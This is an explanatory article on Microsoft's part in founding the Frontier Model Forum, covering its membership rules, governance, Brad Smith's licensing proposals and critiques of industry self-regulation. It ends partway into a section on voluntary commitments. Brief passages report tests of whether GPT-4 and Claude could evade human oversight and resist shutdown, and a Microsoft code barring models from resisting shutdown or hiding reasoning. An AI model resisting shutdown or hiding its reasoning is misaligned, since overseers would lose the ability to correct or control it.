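# Microsoft's role in founding the Frontier Model Forum

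## How the Forum was founded and what Microsoft signed up to

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which several of the largest AI companies work on the safety of their most capable models. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and securing advanced models, supports outside research and runs a system for members to warn each other about threats and weaknesses. It is not a regulator, and no law requires companies to join.

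On 21 July 2023, five days before the Forum's launch, Microsoft and six other AI companies made similar voluntary commitments to the White House. Zakrzewski and Tiku list some of them in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up*: the companies would submit their systems to independent tests, build tools that tell the public when AI has generated an image or video, and share safety data with the government and outside academics. All four of the Forum's founders signed the commitments, which had no legal force. Congress was still in the early stages of drafting a framework for AI, and the European Union's bill, though further along, was years from taking effect.

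### The terms of July 2023

Anthropic (2023) and the other three companies published one joint text, as an editor's note on Google's *Frontier Model Forum* page confirms. They gave the Forum four objectives:

- Advance AI safety research, including independent and standardised evaluations of what models can do and how safe they are.
- Identify best practices for developing and releasing frontier models, and help the public understand the technology.
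- Share knowledge about risks with policymakers, academics, civil society and other companies.
- Support applications that address society's greatest challenges. The examples were climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

The companies chose three areas of work for the first year. On best practices, they would promote exchange between industry, governments, civil society and academia, mainly about safety standards. On research, they would identify the most important open questions and coordinate work on topics such as adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone tries to trick it), mechanistic interpretability (working out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose output people struggle to check). The early research priority was a public library of tests and benchmarks. On information sharing,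 they would set up secure channels between companies and governments and adopt responsible disclosure from cybersecurity, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker before making it public. Even at the start, no area of work covered the objective about society's greatest challenges.

To join, an organisation had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety through both technical and institutional measures, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's joint projects and upkeep.

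Microsoft made very few commitments in the text that anyone could later hold it to. The text has no spending figure, no test that a model must pass before release and no penalty for a member that falls short. The easiest promises to check are about setting up the Forum itself, with a charter, funding, an executive board and an advisory board.

On paper, the Forum has since asked more of its members, in terms much more specific than a "strong commitment". According to its *Membership* page, which dates from after Amazon and Meta joined, a member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life, through processes that could delay or suspend a release. The processes only have to be capable of this,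 so a company can meet the condition without ever delaying a release. Members must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

The 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page has a shorter list of objectives: best practices and standards, research, and information sharing. It no longer lists applications for society's greatest challenges, though it still mentions the hope that safe models will "meet society's most pressing needs". The current version keeps the three objectives but changes the wording of the research aim from advancing "independent research and science" to advancing "the science" of safety and security. It also narrows the focus from the wide range of risks the founders mentioned to significant risks to public safety and security, including chemical, biological,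 radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

### Which models count as frontier

Membership turns on the phrase "frontier model", and the Forum has defined it in two quite different ways.

The founders defined frontier models as large-scale machine-learning models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every model on the market, because a model can't exceed the most advanced existing models once it is one of them. Yet members had to deploy frontier models as well as develop them. The founders presumably meant companies that were building the next generation. Zakrzewski and Tiku read the definition that way, and connected it with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remarks earlier that summer that future systems might deserve regulation but current ones did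 not.

By 2024 the Forum had replaced this definition. It now defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months" on ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities.

The change matters for models such as Llama 2, a language model that Meta made freely available in July 2023. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March, so it did not meet the founding definition when the Forum launched on 26 July. On a strict reading, GPT-4 did not meet it either.

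Under the 12-month definition, models on the same day would be compared only with those already in wide use by July 2022. That excludes GPT-4, and also ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. It leaves roughly the generation of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-4 passes easily, and Meta's Llama 2 very probably passes as well. Meta, whose absence from the launch Zakrzewski and Tiku called notable, would have had a frontier model by this standard.

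By 20 May 2024, when Meta joined, GPT-4 had been out for fourteen months and had become one of the models that a frontier model must outperform, so Llama 2 no longer qualified. Meta had released Llama 3 by then. The Forum also asks for evidence that a company has the expertise and resources to build or deploy frontier models, which is easier to show than a winning benchmark score. In general, a model stops counting as a frontier model one year after a better one comes into wide use, so a developer can trail the leader by almost a year and still qualify. The Forum says this breadth is intentional and meant to bring in more organisations that are in a position to contribute.

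Legislators instead use fixed thresholds for the computing operations used in training. The threshold is 10^25 in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). A model above one of these thresholds stays above it whatever competitors release, but under the Forum's definition it can stop being a frontier model from one month to the next without having changed.

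### Legal form, money and board

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under American tax law, the category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. These organisations exist to advance the common interests of a line of business. They pay no income tax, but they aren't charities, which come under section 501(c)(3). They may lobby, though the Forum says it does not.

Siviq, a site that reproduces non-profits' tax filings, has the Forum's first return, which covers July 2023 to June 2024. The legal entity is Frontier Model Forum Inc, a Delaware corporation with an address in Palo Alto, California. It took in $2 million in membership dues that year and spent just over $1 million. Chris Meserole came from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and started as executive director in October 2023. The Forum hired its first employee the following March. Operating revenue later reached $3 million,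 according to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

The return doesn't break down dues by member, so it is unclear how much of this came from Microsoft. At the end of the year the Forum was still owed exactly $500,000, equal to a quarter of the dues. The four founders may have been charged equal shares and one had not yet paid, but this is a guess.

The Forum has one class of voting member, and each voting member appoints one director. Microsoft therefore has the same formal weight as any other member. It held one of four board seats among the founders, and has held one of six since Amazon and Meta joined.

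Natasha Crampton has held Microsoft's seat on the Forum's board. The return for 2023–24 and the annual report of December 2025 both list Crampton as a director, and the annual report gives Crampton's position as vice president and chief responsible AI officer at Microsoft. Some wiki pages name Brad Smith instead and cite the launch announcement, but the announcement only quotes Smith and names no directors. The Forum's *Meet Chris Meserole* page reprints that quotation alongside those of executives from the other founding companies, also without mentioning a board role. The wiki pages therefore appear to have misread a press quotation. Neither the return nor the annual report covers 2026, and Microsoft could have changed its appointee since.

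The Frontier Model Forum's membership has changed little. It announced Amazon and Meta as new members in May 2024, and its board list of December 2025 has one director each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Publications* page, which lists its output and news up to 31 July 2026, records no departures and no new members after Amazon and Meta, so the membership appears to be the same in late 2026.

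### Microsoft among the founders

Microsoft was one of four equal signatories in July 2023. Speaking for the company, Smith, its vice chair and president and the head of its legal and policy side, called the Forum "a vital step". Microsoft took on no task in the joint text that the other three didn't also take on, and the text doesn't indicate whose idea the Forum was.

Microsoft stood out among the four founders for its ties to another signatory, OpenAI. It had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and another $2 billion by the end of 2022. In January 2023, six months before the Forum's launch, it announced a further $10 billion over several years, a significant portion of which OpenAI was to spend on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft was thus OpenAI's main investor and its cloud supplier, and it built products on OpenAI's models. Two of the four founders therefore had a large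 financial interest in common, which matters when the Forum presents a position as the shared view of separate firms.

The relationship also makes it hard to say how Microsoft met the first condition of membership. The founders never explained how any of them met it, and they had no one to apply to. Microsoft clearly met the deployment half, since it had put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot and sold access to OpenAI's models through Azure. But OpenAI had developed GPT-4. Microsoft could fairly claim a part in that development because it had supplied money and the computing platform, but it had released no comparable model of its own. If "develop and deploy" meant that a company must do both itself, Microsoft's case in 2023 was weak.

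Under the current criteria, which require the ability to "develop or deploy at scale" frontier models, Microsoft would have qualified as a deployer alone. It isn't clear that the Forum meant anything by replacing "and" with "or", since the introduction to the *Membership* page still uses "develop and deploy" a few lines above that criterion.

Microsoft has since become a developer in its own right. In October 2025, a new deal with OpenAI lifted a contractual restriction on Microsoft independently pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work). An agreement in April 2026 ended Microsoft's role as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, though Microsoft kept the first right to supply it. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was 27% after the 2025 deal and about 23% in 2026.

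In October 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's in-house models, published an article on its frontier pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model (Microsoft AI, 2026). Its MAI range by then included a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, as well as models for code, speech, transcription and images. Microsoft advertises MAI-Thinking-1 as having "competitive reasoning" at a "mid-weight price". To count as a frontier model under the Forum's definition in October 2026, it would have had to outperform everything in wide use since October 2025, which a product description can't establish. But Microsoft can now claim to *develop* large models without relying on OpenAI's work.

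Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct that bars its in-house models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reported that the draft runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide development from 2027. The code is separate from the Forum.

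Microsoft is not listed as a participant in two other initiatives from the same month. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which founded the Forum with Microsoft, were planning a new standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Neither report establishes whether Microsoft was invited to take part or whether it declined.

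## Brad Smith's case for an industry body alongside regulation

At the Forum's launch, Smith said that companies that create AI have a responsibility to ensure that it is "safe, secure, and remains under human ...", and he called the Forum a "vital step" in bringing the technology sector together. He had spent the previous two months asking governments to regulate companies like Microsoft, and he never presented the Forum as a replacement for that. His short launch statement could pass for an argument that companies should police themselves only if read without that context.

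Brad Smith set out his programme in Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), a 42-page paper published on 25 May. In the foreword, he argued that the guardrails for AI "should not be left to technology companies alone". He made the case to a European audience in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally* (2023) and in a speech in Brussels on 29 June.

### The May 2023 blueprint

Microsoft made five proposals:

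1. Build on existing government frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American standards agency. Microsoft promised to apply it to all its AI services, and wanted companies that sell critical AI systems to the federal government to attest that they did the same.
2. Require "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids and water systems.
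3. Regulate each layer of the technology separately, with existing law for applications and new licences for the most capable models and the data centres that run them.
4. Make AI more transparent, and give academics and non-profits access to it. Microsoft promised an annual transparency report and backed a public register of high-risk systems.
5. Form public-private partnerships to deal with the social problems that new technology brings. One model was the Christchurch Call, which governments and technology companies signed after a gunman livestreamed an attack on two New Zealand mosques in 2019.

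Licensing was the most demanding of these ideas. Altman had asked Congress for a licensing regime the week before. Microsoft endorsed his request and called for a new agency to run it. A developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and have both its own staff and outside experts test the model before release. Monitoring would continue after release.

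Microsoft left open which models would need a licence. It suggested starting with a threshold for the computing power used in training, then moving quickly to one based on what models can do. It expected the first threshold to go out of date, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

Data centres that test or run these models would need licences too. Their operators would have to meet security requirements and, for sensitive uses, know who their customers were, much as banks must under anti-money-laundering rules.

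The government would define which systems need safety brakes. Developers would build in a way to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Operators would test the systems regularly. The systems would run only in licensed data centres, so that the data centre's operator could step in if the first brake failed. Microsoft compared these safety brakes with the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854 by cutting his own elevator's cable in front of a crowd.

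Microsoft anticipated the worry that a very capable system might get around its safety brakes. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, had found neither model capable enough to evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. That finding covered only the models of early 2023. By September 2026, Microsoft took the problem seriously enough to ban resisting shutdown in the draft code for its own models.

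The paper predates the Forum, but one promise in it nearly describes such a body. Microsoft said it would work with other industry leaders and with governments on new standards for highly capable models. It named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which later founded the Forum with Microsoft, as companies whose ideas would help.

Microsoft seems to have seen the Forum more as part of company practice than of government policy. In a later report on AI in the United Kingdom, Microsoft described the Forum in the section on responsible development, next to its own red team, and the five-point blueprint in a separate section on governance.

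### The antitrust safe harbour

Microsoft's blueprint doesn't discuss antitrust law or ask for an antitrust safe harbour for joint safety research, though some accounts report such a request.

Rivals would have good reason to want a safe harbour before founding a body like the Forum. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and some useful safety agreements could appear to do so. If four companies agree to hold back any model that fails a common test, they have also agreed to limit what they sell. If they compare the dangers of unreleased models, each may learn what the others plan to launch and when.

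A safe harbour would define the joint work that companies may do and protect them from antitrust claims over it. American law already offers weaker protection. Since 1984, companies that notify the government of a joint research venture have had to pay only actual damages, instead of triple, if they lose an antitrust case over it.

The four companies founded the Forum without a new antitrust exemption, and the members' later agreement on sharing information includes its own antitrust terms. In his Senate testimony that September, Smith came closest to the subject when he said local news publishers should be free to negotiate collectively over AI companies' use of their work.

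### Smith's Senate testimony

Smith appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, seven weeks after the Forum's launch, to discuss a legislative framework proposed by Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. They wanted licences for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, an independent oversight body, transparency rules, and liability for companies whose products cause harm.

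In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step". He wrote that the risks of the most capable models were too important to address through "self-regulation alone". He also wanted Congress to replace Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, with something better suited to AI.

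At the hearing, Smith called licensing "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025). He added that it would not be enough for every problem, and that the Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still have to judge the use of AI in new drugs.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Smith on who would need a licence. Smith said it would mostly be a licence to deploy, which the developer would need before releasing a model, just as Boeing must get a new plane certified before an airline can fly it. For training, developers might only have to tell an independent authority when a run began and ended. This was narrower than Microsoft's blueprint, which covered licences to "develop or deploy" a model.

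Smith did not mention the Forum in his written testimony or at the hearing, though he brought up the White House voluntary commitments in both. The hearing lasted more than two hours, and he had a clear chance to mention the Forum when Blumenthal asked him directly whether a licensing regime and an oversight body would be enough. The omission suggests that the Forum was not central to his case for regulation.

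### How the argument fits together

An argument for the Forum's place in Smith's programme can be pieced together from what he and Microsoft said in 2023, though he never presented it as a single argument.

Smith's case starts from the fact that developers know the most about their models, though Microsoft admitted that even they sometimes discover what a model can do only after a limited release. A government that wanted to set a licensing threshold in 2023 would have needed developers' help, which Microsoft offered.

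Law is also slow, and companies can agree on tests and change their products while legislators are still working out definitions. NIST needed a year and a half of intensive work to complete a voluntary framework. Smith told Hawley that when the Bing chatbot urged a journalist to leave his wife, Microsoft fixed it in a day.

Smith told Ossoff that a workable system needed industry standards, national regulation and international coordination, and that civil aviation had worked this way since the 1940s. He listed them in that order but didn't quite say that each had to come before the next. The order suggests that companies should develop common practices first, and governments should then turn the good ones into binding rules. The Forum would come at the start, because a single company can't set a common standard and a government can't easily write rules around practices that don't exist yet.

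This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on governments doing their part, because only a legislature can turn an industry body's standards into law. Blumenthal hoped to have legislation by the end of 2023, but the year ended without it. If legislation never comes, only the self-regulation that Smith himself called insufficient will remain.

At the hearing, Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children. Smith replied that he wasn't asking for trust: "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. He also asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Bing's chatbot from 13, but Smith would not commit to it.

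The comparison with aviation also has problems. An aviation regulator can ground a plane, while the Forum has no power to stop a release. A regulator that relies on companies for expertise may also come to rely on their judgement. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

### Would licensing protect large companies?

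The main objection to Microsoft's programme is that licences favour companies that are already large. Outside testing, risk assessments and secure data centres are expensive, and a big company can spread the cost over far more revenue. In May 2023, Microsoft had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, more than a third of them full time, while many start-ups have fewer employees in total.

Microsoft also stood to gain as a cloud provider. Under its plan, developers of the most capable models would have to use licensed data centres, which Microsoft was well placed to run.

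William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, told the same hearing that AI tools should not be "concentrated in the hands of a few powerful firms". He wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to build and release models without huge barriers. Nvidia had an interest in this too, since more developers would mean more customers for its chips.

Microsoft's main answer was that very few models would need a licence. Smith also acknowledged the danger, telling Ossoff that a licence should not be "so hard that only a small number of big companies can get it". Microsoft said developers could build their own data centres and qualify for a licence, or choose between several licensed providers. It also supported a public computing resource for academics.

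The narrow scope would protect most small companies, which were never going to train a model like GPT-4. It would give much less protection to small companies trying to catch up with the leaders, which are the ones a licence would be most likely to hold back.

Smith also gave a hypothetical example that makes the scope look broader. He said safety controls would also be needed for an academic's open-source model that does only four things well but could be used to create the next pandemic virus. If he is right, the number of models that need oversight will grow as training gets cheaper, and many of their developers will be small. In his written testimony, Smith accepted that the effect on open-source models needed more thought. Neither he nor Microsoft proposed lower fees or a simpler process for small developers.

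Licensing may still be justified even if it keeps some competitors out, for example if a model could help someone start a pandemic. The objection that licences would protect the companies from competition also fits poorly with another common charge, that they created the Forum to avoid regulation. A company that expects this protection has little reason to try to prevent licensing.

### Microsoft's position in 2025 and 2026

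Smith's emphasis had changed by 2025. In 2023 he had urged Congress to act quickly and avoid half measures, but in a January 2025 blog post he argued that the United States could not afford to slow its private sector with heavy-handed regulation. This doesn't strictly contradict the blueprint, since Microsoft had wanted licensing for only a small class of models. Smith does not appear to have renewed or withdrawn the call for a licensing agency since 2023.

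Microsoft has instead put its effort into testing and voluntary cooperation. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, which continues a promise made in the blueprint, lists work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and with AI safety and security institutes. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft announced work on evaluating AI with the American centre and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Microsoft's 2023 proposal included this kind of model testing by government experts, but it also included an agency that can refuse permission, which is still missing.

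Smith has continued to form industry coalitions. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, he announced the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group of sixteen companies from eleven countries. GZERO Media (2026) summarised his case for it as "shared principles, independent assessments, and real accountability".

Microsoft's clearest recent statement on regulation is a joint one. On 9 November 2026 it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, at a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted and Smith attended by video. Six countries and ten companies signed, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Of the Forum's six members, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta and Amazon did not.

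In the text on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) page, the signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". They also commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards. This commitment is close to the industry standards that Smith described to Ossoff. The language on regulation is much vaguer than his 2023 position, because a government could satisfy it either by licensing models or by asking companies for little more than disclosure.

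Signing also commits Microsoft to little. The Government of the Netherlands classes the text as a diplomatic statement on its page *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The signatories credit several earlier efforts with preparing the ground, including companies' safety commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but they do not name the Forum.

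Microsoft's policy requests have therefore changed more than its stated beliefs. It still supports regulation in general terms, but it has largely stopped arguing publicly for licensing, the most specific and demanding part of its 2023 programme.

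## The case against industry self-governance

Critics attacked the Forum from the day it launched, although many of them wanted binding government rules, which Smith had also been asking Congress for. They doubted that an industry body would help bring about such rules.

### Delay and distraction

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the Financial Times that regulation "needs to come externally", from a government that represents the people. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech's 'Frontier Model Forum' Tackles 'Responsible AI'*, she also argued that fear of machines taking over distracts people from data theft, surveillance and the spread of gig work.

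Consumer advocates had already accused earlier technology bodies of causing delay. Zakrzewski and Tiku reported that these advocates saw self-regulation as a distraction that derails legislation.

The founders can answer that they have asked for legislation themselves. Smith supported licensing, and by July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published a plan for regulation. *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three wanted independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role.

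In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out in *What normal Americans not AI companies want for AI* that OpenAI always qualified its calls for regulation. It wanted rules for artificial general intelligence, or for models above some threshold, which left out everything it already sold. A company can sincerely support such a law and still prefer it partly because it is narrower than the alternatives. This description only partly fits Microsoft, whose blueprint also called for applying existing law to AI applications.

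It is hard to show that the Forum delayed regulation. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws on frontier models since 2023. Congress has not passed a licensing law, but it had also failed to pass a general privacy law for years before the Forum existed. Bender's charge needs evidence that lawmakers held back because of the Forum, and no such evidence could have existed on launch day.

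The charge of distraction is partly out of date. The Forum concentrates on people who misuse AI for weapons or cyberattacks, and the cyberattacks are already happening. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole told a House subcommittee that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage from reconnaissance to data theft, and that criminals with little skill were selling AI-generated ransomware.

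Still, no title on the Frontier Model Forum's list of publications up to July 2026 is about any of the harms Bender listed. The closest is a brief on adversarial distillation, which means training a rival model on another company's outputs against its terms of service. That brief is about outsiders taking from companies like the Forum's members, whereas Bender was worried about what those companies take from everyone else.

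### Companies as judges of their own products

Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, objected to the companies' incentives. In Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023), Chowdhury responded to the companies' claim that they understand the harms best because they build the models, saying this is "as if you're asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change". In August 2023, Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey also argued in the online publication Reworked that companies cannot judge themselves.

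Linda Griffin, head of public policy at Mozilla, wrote in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI* (2023) that companies had spent decades ignoring rules they had written for themselves, first on the internet and then on social media. The article gives no example. Mozilla's Firefox browser competes with Google's and Microsoft's browsers, so Mozilla has its own reasons to want limits on those companies.

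Chowdhury wanted an independent body made up of governments, civil society, international representatives and companies, including those that only build on other firms' models. One partial example was Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about removing content. A trust pays the board's members, so Meta doesn't control the money, and the board's decisions are enforceable.

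The Frontier Model Forum's members pay for it and appoint its directors. The Forum's *Our purpose* promised an advisory board of people from different backgrounds, but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and a board of member representatives.

A defender can reply that the Forum writes guidance, such as how to test a model for biological risks, and doesn't judge anyone. Writing that guidance takes knowledge that few outsiders have. Chowdhury accepted that companies need a safe place to experiment and compare practices, and called the Forum a step in the right direction. She hoped it would quickly open up to governments and civil society, but three years later its six members are all companies.

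The oil comparison is also a little unfair. An oil company profits when people burn its oil, which causes the damage, while an AI company gains nothing when someone uses its model to attack a hospital. Chowdhury herself said that companies want to reduce harm because people avoid harmful products. But this incentive protects customers better than everyone else, and the hospital may not be a customer of the AI company.

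Outside auditors could supply the judgement that self-governance lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that they verify developers' safety claims using secure access to confidential information. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if a developer tried to deceive the auditor. The paper finds that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in older industries.

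Someone also has to pay the auditors. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed that developers pay private regulators, which governments would license and hold to account. *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law & AI, states the obvious objection in its title.

### Is the Forum a lobby?

Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested on launch day that the Forum might be the first true AI lobby. Mark Fagan, who teaches at Harvard's Kennedy School and has written a book on lobbying, told Confino that any organisation's attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google responded to Confino's questions by pointing to the press release.

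Fagan argued that the companies know how they built a model, what data they used and what it produced, while regulators are outsiders who "will always be behind". Regulators therefore have to rely on the companies' knowledge. But only regulators can make the rules, so Fagan thought they were responsible for resisting undue influence. He didn't accuse the companies of bad faith, and he expected lawmakers to be cautious about the Forum but still use it.

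The Frontier Model Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying". Meserole told the House subcommittee on 4 June 2026 that the Forum has a policy against lobbying and that he would not advocate specific policy measures.

He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels". The Forum runs one of those existing channels. He asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to the government might become public. He also said that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would be ineffective without action on adversarial distillation. Such action would protect the public from models without safeguards and also shield the Forum's members from cheaper competitors.

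Antitrust requests from AI companies attract particular suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Meserole made a milder request for guidance, which would only explain the existing law.

The Forum has also submitted five public comments since September 2024. Four concerned work by NIST or its AI centre, on subjects such as testing standards and the security of AI agents. The other, *FMF Response* (2025), answered a White House request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. In it, the Forum asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI, lead on international standards and build facilities for national security testing. It supported having government experts test models before and after release, but only in voluntary programmes. It took no position on licensing or on any bill.

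Fagan and the Forum can both be right because they define lobbying differently. The Lobbying Disclosure Act, the main federal law on the subject, does not count testimony to a congressional committee or written replies to an agency's published request for comments as lobbying contacts. The Forum's testimony and comments appear to fit these exceptions, but they are lobbying by Fagan's broader definition because the Forum wrote them to influence policy.

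The Forum's policy still has some value, because opponents can read and answer its published advice, which they can't do with a private conversation. But the members have their own lobbyists for particular bills, and an organisation that recommends only voluntary measures can influence the debate without mentioning a bill.

### What binds the members

The Forum has not published any rule for auditing, penalising or expelling a member. None appears on its mission or membership pages or in its list of publications. A technical report from August 2025 covers third-party assessments, but it is part of a series of guidance on safety frameworks. The Forum's bylaws may let the board remove a member, as many associations' bylaws do, but outsiders cannot hold a company to an unpublished rule.

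Griffin argued that without enforceable penalties or a watchdog, promises of AI safety are just a "handshake agreement" that companies are likely to break. David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, explained why even a well-meaning company might break them. Harris (2024) told a Senate subcommittee that in 2018 Meta reduced the number of viral videos on its platforms so that users' time there would be better spent. TikTok then drew users away with such videos, and Facebook and Instagram now promote the same kind of video to win them back.

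The best reply is that companies can influence one another without formal penalties. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe three ways this could happen: members shame those who fall behind, new norms become established inside companies, and good practices spread. They tested the idea on Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry.

### Responsible Care

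The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required a programme to reduce pollution but set no target for the reduction. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote about Responsible Care, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

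American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government, so King and Lenox could measure what members did. They used data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. For each year, they estimated the expected emissions of a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate, and averaged the scores for each firm.

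Members started out dirtier than comparable firms, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly than non-members. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. But they found no evidence that it helped its members improve. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could point to real progress that the programme might not have caused.

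Companies chose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. If the firms with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the programme would look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using features of a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. They studied 1,523 firms with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, and again found no reduction on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7–9% more toxic air pollution for their size than similar plants owned by non-members. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year of those cuts.

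Both studies cover the programme before outside certification began in 2002. The programme now requires third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Overview*. The older version looks more like the Forum, which asks its members for processes and published guidelines but sets no common limit on risk and publishes no audits of them.

### The nuclear exception

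Defenders of self-regulation usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and experts from other power companies to inspect every American reactor about every two years. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants down or delay starting them until they had fixed safety problems. Its ratings also affect companies' insurance costs. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none by 2010, while workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO may not be responsible for all of this improvement, because government regulation also became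 stricter after the Three Mile Island accident.

INPO's authority took time to build. According to a presentation on the website of CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged it in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more power. INPO can now take a complaint to a company's board, and its pressure has led to changes of leadership. In a separate presentation, Ellis, INPO's former head, also credited a shared crisis and one strong industry leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power.

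King and Lenox draw on Joseph Rees's work to explain why INPO succeeded where Responsible Care did not. INPO dealt with fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them. It also had the Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind it as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

The Forum shares some of these features. It has only six members, and its policy against lobbying resembles INPO's refusal to advocate for nuclear power. But its members compete fiercely, it doesn't inspect them, and no American agency can order them to withdraw a model the way the nuclear regulator can close a plant. INPO's success is therefore better evidence for Smith's 2023 programme, which combined industry standards with a licensing agency, than for the Forum as it now operates.

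The standards body that three of the Forum's founders are planning could be stronger than the Forum itself. OpenAI confirmed the project in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies' model is FINRA, which supervises American brokers. FINRA answers to a government agency and can fine brokers and bar them from the industry. It isn't clear how many of those powers the companies would accept.

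### How well companies kept their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test of AI companies' voluntary promises. It scored the 16 companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024.

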